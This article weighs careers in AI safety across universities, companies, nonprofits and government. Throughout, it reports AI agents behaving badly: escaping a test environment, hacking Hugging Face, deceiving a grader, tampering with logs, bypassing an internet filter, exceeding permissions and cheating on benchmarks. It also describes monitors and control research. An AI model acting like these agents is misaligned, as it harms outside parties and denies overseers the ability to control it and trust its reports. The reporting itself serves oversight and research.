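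People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) needed help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. But between March and October, the share of such tasks they completed without help rose from 13% to 35%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié des missions de recherche*. For two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. These are also OpenAI's own estimates.

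Two experiments from the summer of 2026 give a better idea of which research AI can already do. The first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten faults to correct in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the score to choose the next attempt. A doctoral student at most universities could do this work.

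The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new training closed. For each benchmark it was:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of one third but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

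The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

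Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck also raised its score. The team excluded the roughly 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that involved cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data. The paper's title limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure, but Anthropic announced the results under a broader title, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour.

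The second experiment gave agents open questions to answer, with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data differ from what a model was trained on. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

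They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiment. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

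Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. A later run on one of the questions, with a different company's model and software, had nearly all the same problems. Both experiments mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the results probably differed mainly because of the task. The agents did well when people had already decided what counted as success, but badly when the agents had to decide this themselves.

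A larger project this autumn had broadly similar results. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks, reviewed one another's work and started a journal. AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human preprints and gave the agents higher average marks for rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but lower ones for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). People had set the general directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics. The marks deserve some scepticism, because one of the AI reviewing tools that Kirgis and colleagues used recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

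### What is left for human researchers

If AI will soon do a piece of research cheaply, a person who does it now mainly gets the result sooner. A student who spends a year on a better way to reduce flattery by AI models might give developers the method a few months before an AI agent would have found it. Those months could matter if a dangerous model appears during that time, but usually they won't. A way to measure a fault that nobody can yet measure is worth more, because agents can then start to work on the fault.

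In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction. He thinks designing and running experiments is the most obvious fit for AI, and treats choosing what to measure as closer to conceptual work, which depends on theory and judgement. Such work can also be done outside universities, but much of it needs little computing power. Gleave's case for a doctorate is also strongest for this kind of work, provided the student finds people who can teach her which results matter for safety.

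People will also have to check what the agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Some questions have no clear test of success, so the agents and their supervisors may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. A benchmark can't catch an error in the reasoning behind it, but someone who has spent years learning how research goes wrong may notice it. Doctoral training doesn't guarantee this, though, and the people who need to notice the error may work inside a company.

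The tools will probably change the multiplier argument too. A supervisor whose students each direct several agents could get more research from the same eight places. But TechRadar reported that the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. That is about $600,000 over 250 working days, while Krueger once expected to spend about $1 million a year on his whole university group. The two summer experiments were much cheaper, so academics can afford to automate particular projects, even if they can't afford to work as company researchers do.

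Companies may also refuse to sell universities access to the best automated researchers. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it to the public. The most common reason given for keeping it was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, and a company might gain more by using it for its own research than by selling it to customers.

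## Working inside an AI company or an independent organisation

Companies may keep their best research systems to themselves, and researchers can respond by joining one of these companies. They build the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, so their staff can test a model before anyone else, correct its faults and argue against its release. Someone who wants to examine those systems without being paid by the companies can instead join a nonprofit that companies have agreed to give access.

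### Safety work that only staff can do

Some safety work exists only inside a company. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once on its main internal platform (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000 actions. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). An employee who finds a better way to choose those 50 makes thousands of working agents a little safer straight away. A professor who invented the same method would have to wait for Anthropic to use it.

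The bigger claim is that staff influence their company's decisions. This reduces the risk only if staff notice a danger and managers then do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a partial test of this claim.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone realising. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had its own safety staff, but it still learned about the attack after Hugging Face did. People working inside a company have the chance to find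 such problems, but they can miss them if they don't check the right systems.

OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, link the pause to the hack. OpenAI was therefore responding to an incident that another company had made public.

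Safety staff presumably worked out what had to change before training could restart. OpenAI also says that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers, and that it grew faster after the incident. Staff who already have a plan may have most influence just after something has gone wrong, when managers need one.

The second pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

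If the first account is right, OpenAI reacted within five days to something that seems to have hurt nobody, after missing two months of hacking earlier in the year. Better monitoring is a likely reason, and safety staff build the monitoring. But politicians were also watching by then. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, had called the July attack a possible catalyst for legislation and wanted to co-sponsor a bill to set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. OpenAI had good reasons to avoid another incident even if none of its own staff had argued for a pause.

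### A withheld model and an open letter

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety staff matter. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No accident involving the model had embarrassed the company, which gave up the launch because someone had written a test, run it and reported the result.

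How much credit the testers deserve is still unclear. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had just paused training twice over similar behaviour, so the same result might not have stopped a release a year earlier. A company can also still use an unreleased model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal.

Employees have also bypassed their managers to appeal to governments. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to control the speed of frontier AI development. The letter depended on staff being willing to sign it, so an incident or an outside campaign can't fully explain it. Their decision to address it to governments suggests that many of them doubted their own company could or would slow down alone.

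The letter did get a careful hearing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recalls its assessment of the letter's claims. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was less clear about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It proposes setting a threshold for severe risk and giving companies that cross it an incentive to move resources away from the riskiest research. The institute was still unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. The letter therefore influenced a policy debate, but that is not the same as changing what a company does.

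Resigning can attract more attention than signing. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Ghaffary says his departure added to public anxiety about the risk. People listened because he had worked there, but an employee can only resign once, and afterwards she can't test the company's next model.

### What companies promise and publish

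In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the new policy lets Anthropic carry on when the race is close, which is when races are most dangerous.

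Anthropic has not given up pausing altogether. It says it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. Its safety staff may also have supported the change of policy. But people who joined because of the pledge have learned that managers can withdraw it, and they should judge a company by how it would treat them if its promises changed.

A company also controls what its staff can say publicly. OpenAI's policy, legal and communications staff seem to review papers unevenly. A former researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose a safety team gets five reassuring results and five worrying ones, and the reviewers approve four of the reassuring results but only one of the worrying ones. Even if every published paper is accurate, 80% of the results outsiders see will be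 reassuring, compared with 50% of the results the team found.

The review may have become stricter with commercial success. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been relatively free to do research with no commercial use, but thought this was probably harder now. However, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. Soni reports that it began with six cases. The reports should help outsiders, although OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

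### Six percent of research computing

Anthropic has published a rare estimate of how much of its research computing power a company uses for safety. In the sample week of 13–20 July 2026, the share was about 6%. For research that AI carried out itself, it was 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this estimate as one of several figures the public could use to follow what companies do.

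The 6% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing power can be a larger share of the effort. One week is too short to tell whether the share is rising.

Even so, 6% is well below what others have promised or asked for. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the computing power it had then secured on aligning superintelligence, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a researcher choosing where to work, though, a small share of a company's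 computing power may be a lot. Six percent of 100,000 GPUs is 6,000, more than the UK's Isambard-AI has in total.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what a larger share would achieve. If s is safety's share of all the company's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, safety knowledge grows at a speed proportional to:

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

When safety gets 5% of a company's computing, the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing because the company also learns by studying the models its customers use. The other half depends on dedicated computing, which has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster. In the main scenario, very rapid progress lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in loss of control. Raising safety's share to about 15% by taking computing from customers reduces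 that chance to 58%.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the formula for learning. But if the model is even roughly right, an employee who persuaded her managers to triple the share would probably do far more good than she could with her own experiments. That is a strong reason to join a company only for people who could become senior enough to influence such decisions.

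### Pay, teams and the choice of problem

In 2022, after a doctorate at the University of Washington, Rowan Zellers turned down all his university job offers and chose OpenAI. He explains his decision in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*. He built AI systems that combine language and vision. Building one and showing that it worked at larger scale could take years of students' time and more than $100,000 in computing, and the cost kept rising. He worried that all academics might have stopped working on such systems by the time he came up for tenure, in about seven years.

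He also disliked the idea of constantly switching between teaching, grant applications, committees and managing computers. At OpenAI he could concentrate on one problem as part of a team. He thought a professor's success depends on helping each student build a separate research agenda, which makes it harder for the students to work together on one big system.

David Krueger chose academia, and after about a year at Cambridge he was enjoying the job tremendously. Teaching took less time than he had expected, though marking took more. He suspected that companies preferred large group projects chosen by their leaders. Someone with inside knowledge of DeepMind replied that its projects were larger than those in academia, but that leaders mostly did not choose them. Staff there could also save time by using colleagues' software for running large models, which a doctoral student might have to write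 herself.

Zellers thought a professor's freedom was partly theoretical, because she may lack the money or support to do what she wants. He wrote that work in a company has to fit the product, and that his did. A safety researcher can't count on that fit, because a company can sell a better system for understanding images but not evidence that its current product deceives people. Zellers was also writing only half a year after he joined, when most people still like a job they have chosen.

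The average doctoral student in computer science receives roughly a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee, according to Transformer. Over a five-year doctorate, the difference adds up to about four years of the employee's salary, although few new graduates would start at the median. By MacAskill's argument for well-paid jobs, a well-paid employee could also give money to safety research.

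Universities and companies offer different kinds of job security. Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, but Zellers pointed out that she can't easily find another post, whereas AI researchers in industry can change employers quickly. This matters for safety because an employee with other offers risks less by objecting to what her company does. Zellers also repeated the common advice that it is easier to move from a university to a company than to move back. Someone who is unsure therefore has a reason to start in a university, provided she thinks there is time to move later.

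### Research by agreement

Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine the freedom of a university with the pace of a company. Their staff don't have to defend an AI product or satisfy a tenure committee, and they can publish as soon as they think a result is ready.

A nonprofit can also see what several companies are doing at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment, inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. A company's own safety team would have struggled to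 write this report, because rival companies would not have shown it their models.

But only a few organisations have this kind of access. A researcher working alone on a grant can't expect an invitation from OpenAI, so she has roughly the same models to study as a professor, and less computing power. Entering the field this way is also getting harder. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The applicants it rejects probably also want to reduce catastrophic risk, so one more good applicant adds little.

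### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what independent researchers can achieve and how much they depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under a contract with METR. They first visited for two days from 29 July, and OpenAI invited them back twice. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, four weeks after they first arrived. NeurIPS takes about four times as long to decide on a paper.

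*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sought to explain the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be isolated but had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given them impossible tasks. Within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) summarised in a post with the same title, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. But they wrongly came to believe that the grading system would fail them for cheating, so they spent days trying to deceive it and tried to tamper with the logs. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves to get information for the group.

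This was the most complete account of the attack so far, according to The Indian Express. But the investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), although the agents had been active for two months.

OpenAI eventually gave the team more than 1,000 very long transcripts. To read them all in six days, each of the three people would have had to read at least 55 a day. They stayed until ten at night and had AI models do much of the reading. These models resembled the ones under investigation, and Wijk said they were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Cotra said the team learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had not extended its original invitation,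 the report would not have included this.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, complained that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, which he thought probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had set an important precedent by inviting the researchers and supporting publication of their report, and that it would use what it had learned to improve future investigations.

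Shortly after OpenAI admitted the attack, METR had said that a proper investigation would have to let outsiders run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and analyse the training data. OpenAI's terms fell well short of this. Logs show what the agents did in July, but an investigator has to test the same models in other circumstances to find out whether they would have done something worse there. She also has to trace the behaviour back to their training to find out why they behave this way.

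Others want to take the decision away from the companies. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong called for the kind of access American investigators have after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have secrets to protect.

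Evaluators who get more access may have less freedom to publish. OpenAI removed almost nothing important from the August report apart from the omissions noted in the text. METR's later study of how far AI was speeding up work at Anthropic took months and went much deeper. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers have to take METR's word for those conclusions. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but their freedom to publish will matter just as much as their access.

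### Funders and friends

METR needs AI companies to invite it in, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them. It acknowledged in a footnote to its August report that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still deny further access to an evaluator that criticises it.

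The money mostly comes from donors connected with effective altruism, most prominently Coefficient Giving. This small group of donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers, including the MATS and ARENA programmes. METR has hired people from Coefficient and from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and Cotra worked for Coefficient before it was renamed. A researcher who loses the confidence of these funders has few other places to apply for funding.

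Donors who worry about catastrophe may be too ready to fund and believe alarming results, while a company has an interest in looking safer than it is. Readers should therefore be a little sceptical of both a reassuring study from a company and an alarming one from a nonprofit.

Personal ties complicate this further. According to Transformer, most safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Its sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited a team, said a small community has practical benefits because it is much easier to work with someone you know than to check whether a stranger is any good. Shlegeris's public criticism of OpenAI's terms in August suggests that these ties don't always keep people quiet,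 though nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to make.

### What forums reward

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, approval comes mainly from other members. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps discussion focused, but it gives newcomers a reason to write what the members already like.

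Krueger had heard that trends, personality and celebrity had too much influence on which forum research people admired, because the forums lacked machine learning's standards of rigour. He also complained that LessWrong had endorsed arguments that depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. Another participant gave the example of "mesa-optimisation", a term for the possibility that training produces a model that itself pursues some goal. This participant thought that people seemed confused and talked past one another in much of the writing about it. People can write many posts about a new term before they agree on how to tell whether a given model is an example of it.

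Forum users reasonably replied that people have to sketch an idea before they can make it precise, and that they can do this together as long as everyone knows the work is only a sketch. The participant who criticised the work on mesa-optimisation agreed that a very new idea doesn't need to be rigorous, but thought that a large and confused literature does. By that standard, a line of research can start on a forum but shouldn't stay there for years.

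Some academics think the same habits affect experiments. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't take part in the academic conferences where others presented them. In 2025 a group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with experiments about 50 years earlier that tested whether apes could learn language. Many of the ape researchers badly wanted the apes to succeed, and saw more in their signs than was there. The 2025 group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

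The Hugging Face attack weakens the sceptics' case, because agents did hide evidence and damage a company unconnected to the test. It is weaker evidence about the agents' motives, which investigators had to infer from logs in a hurry, with help from AI models that were easily misled. A university group could investigate those motives better if it had a year and a company gave it the full transcripts.

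### The three settings compared

The table describes typical positions, but a particular supervisor, manager or funder can make a big difference. "Independent" refers mainly to established nonprofits, since people working alone have less access and less secure pay.

| | Academic | Company | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the newest models | Public models; internal ones only by agreement | Earliest and deepest, but uneven between teams | By agreement, on terms the company sets |
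| Freedom to publish | High | The company reviews work first | High for its own research; companies can withhold what they disclosed in confidence |
| Pay | Low for students, moderate for professors | Highest | Depends on donors; usually below company pay |
| Independence | No employer with AI to sell, but grants and tenure affect the choice of topic | Low, since the employer has a stake in the results | No AI to sell, but few funders and a need for company goodwill |
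| Speed | Months for a paper, years for a doctorate | Can change a model within days; publication may be slow | Weeks for an urgent report |

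## Influencing governments from a university or from inside

METR and other nonprofits can examine a company's models only if the company gives them access. A government can pass laws that require companies to give access, report incidents, or delay a release. Academics can influence governments mainly through research that officials cite, expert reports, testimony, and periods of work in government.

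Officials who need evidence for a rule may find a researcher's published paper without any extra effort from her, though she can't choose what they use it for. An expert report requested by a minister takes months of meetings and drafts, but the minister will probably have to respond to it. Testimony is usually a short statement to a committee of legislators, followed by their questions. It can correct a mistake while a bill can still be changed, but the witness doesn't write the bill. Someone who works in government can help write it and may see confidential information, but she has to work on what ministers want.

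### What legislative staff cite

There is an unusually clear record of what supporters of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, had read. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff member's 29-page analysis for a hearing on the bill, cites four arXiv papers and one journal article as evidence that AI could be dangerous. One of the arXiv papers describes an MIT class in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without training start a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had the names of four suitable pathogens and advice on how to make them.

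The analysis also relies on newspaper articles and on test results that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own models. Two of the four preprints came from Anthropic and the nonprofit Apollo Research. So research didn't need peer review or a university author for the staff member to cite it, which weakens the case for pursuing an academic career to get research cited.

Any single paper probably made little difference. The bill already existed, and the analysis would have had plenty of other examples without the MIT class. The analysis also cites the papers only to describe the risks, and its explanation of what the law should require relies almost entirely on an expert report.

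The effect of testimony is even harder to trace. The law's opening section cites "testimony from legislative hearings", along with the expert report, as evidence that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, but it names no witness. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models.

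### The International AI Safety Report

The California analysis cites the *International AI Safety Report* in at least eight footnotes, far more than it cites any research paper. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for the report, and the UK government commissioned it, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. Bengio chaired both editions, which came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

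More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Specialists commented on early drafts, and then a full draft went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an international panel. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the panel. The writers considered all the comments but decided for themselves what to change. Climate scientists have less freedom, because governments approve the summary of each major UN climate report line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved.

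A university post seems to matter more for advising on the report than for writing it. Seventeen of the 24 senior advisers listed a university affiliation, compared with 11 of the 24 members of the main writing group. Most of the other writers came from nonprofits and think tanks.

The 2026 edition concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. It found that current systems were not yet capable of causing a full loss of control, though they were getting better at relevant skills such as working without supervision. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Tests had also become less reliable, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and behaved differently. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most of these efforts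 were voluntary.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was already a little out of date when it appeared. By July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An official who read only the report would not have expected such an attack so soon, although the attack does not contradict the report, because OpenAI regained control.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, makes no policy recommendations, so nobody can show that a government followed its advice. Officials can use it only as evidence, as the California committee's analysis did with the 2025 edition. The analysis borrowed that edition's three categories of risk and its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may choose the wrong rules if it acts early or act too late if it waits for proof. That helped the committee argue for a law before anyone had proved the danger. This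 use of the report was real but modest for a project with more than 100 experts.

### From a veto to a law in California

California's own expert report had a more direct effect. In 2024 the state legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions before training a frontier model, be able to shut it down, and pay for independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because he thought it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

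*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out nine months later, on 17 June. It set out eight principles and took no position on any particular bill. In July Wiener added rules on disclosure and incidents to SB 53, which until then had mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

Parts of the report went into the law almost word for word. Five of the report's eight principles reappear, some of them shortened, in the opening findings of AGORA's copy of the law. The report named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key ways to make companies more transparent, and the law repeats that sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations.

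The table shows what happened to the main recommendations.

| Subject | Expert report | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies should publish information about risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a safety plan, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Companies must describe their use of outside evaluators, but do not have to use any |
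| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who deal with serious risks, but not contractors |
| Companies covered | Be wary of thresholds based on company size, and make thresholds easy to update | The strictest rules apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department suggests updates each year |

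An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents. The Assembly committee noted that it had matched the experts' advice. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the strictest rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited".

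The July attack on Hugging Face shows the effect of the changes. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. Members of the public can't request the reports. The state will publish its first anonymous summary in 2027.

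Both sides in the debate quoted the experts' report. Anthropic supported the bill and quoted the report's motto, "trust but verify". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted changes, and quoted its warning about thresholds based on company size. Their concern was valid, because a small company can build a dangerous model, but the law kept the revenue threshold. Academics who write a report like this can't stop others from quoting only the parts that suit them.

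The law firms ZwillGen and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) say that SB 53 drew on the report, but many of the ideas were older. SB 1047 already had audits and whistleblower protections, and New York's legislature passed a similar bill, with heavier penalties, around the time the report came out. Senator Wiener's office described SB 53 as a way to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. The report probably helped most by giving a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 a respectable reason to sign a narrower bill. Some law was better than none, but the experts also made it easier to settle for a law without audits.

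Few academics get this opportunity. Of the California report's 23 named contributors, 19 worked at Stanford or Berkeley. Its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. Governments seem to return to people they already know, so a professor outside this group may never be asked, even if they are just as good.

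Academics may also benefit from the law. It includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably at the University of California, to narrow the gap in computing power between universities and companies. California has yet to fund the cluster.

### Inside the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does technical research inside a government. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards. Several of its research leaders came from universities, including Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield of Oxford. David Krueger was a research director on its founding team in 2023, while he was also at Cambridge. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the companies' agreement, as METR does, but it can advise ministers directly on what it learns.

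Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to know about the remaining risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people, especially senior people, than other safety work. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at companies because safety work there speeds up AI too. The post was partly a recruitment advertisement, but the shortage he described is a good reason to expect a large counterfactual impact.

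Irving's first days on the job show how quickly an insider can have an effect. Officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Such plans were later required by SB 53, which described them as already standard practice among the leading developers. Irving was one of many people involved, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had such plans in 2023. Still, a professor who commented a month after the summit could not have changed the wording.

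AISI's research sometimes starts before companies have anything to test. When its staff began to study how to contain an AI that works against its developer, no company was using such defences, so the staff split into two teams, one to simulate the defences and the other to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to monitor their own agents. Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this, and the companies had their own reasons for doing it.

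Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving AISI for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, and said he would continue to advise AISI. He called working there his favourite job so far and wrote that his reasons for joining still held, so his departure is not evidence that government work had disappointed him.

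When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside a company. He now calls this a "bad take". Some experiments need a company's largest training runs or full access to its newest models. But he thinks safety teams in companies pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outsiders could try others. He was arguing for independent organisations, but the argument also supports universities.

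He says he saw many cases in which technical research influenced important policy choices. Most happened in private, so outsiders can't check how often the research changed a decision rather than supporting one ministers had already made.

### When politicians want something else

Good advice may achieve nothing if the people in power don't want it. In September 2026, seven months after Bengio's report came out, President Trump rejected AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. The accord he signed with six technology companies two weeks later is voluntary and has no legal force. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not among the 29 countries that nominated someone to the report's panel, though China is.

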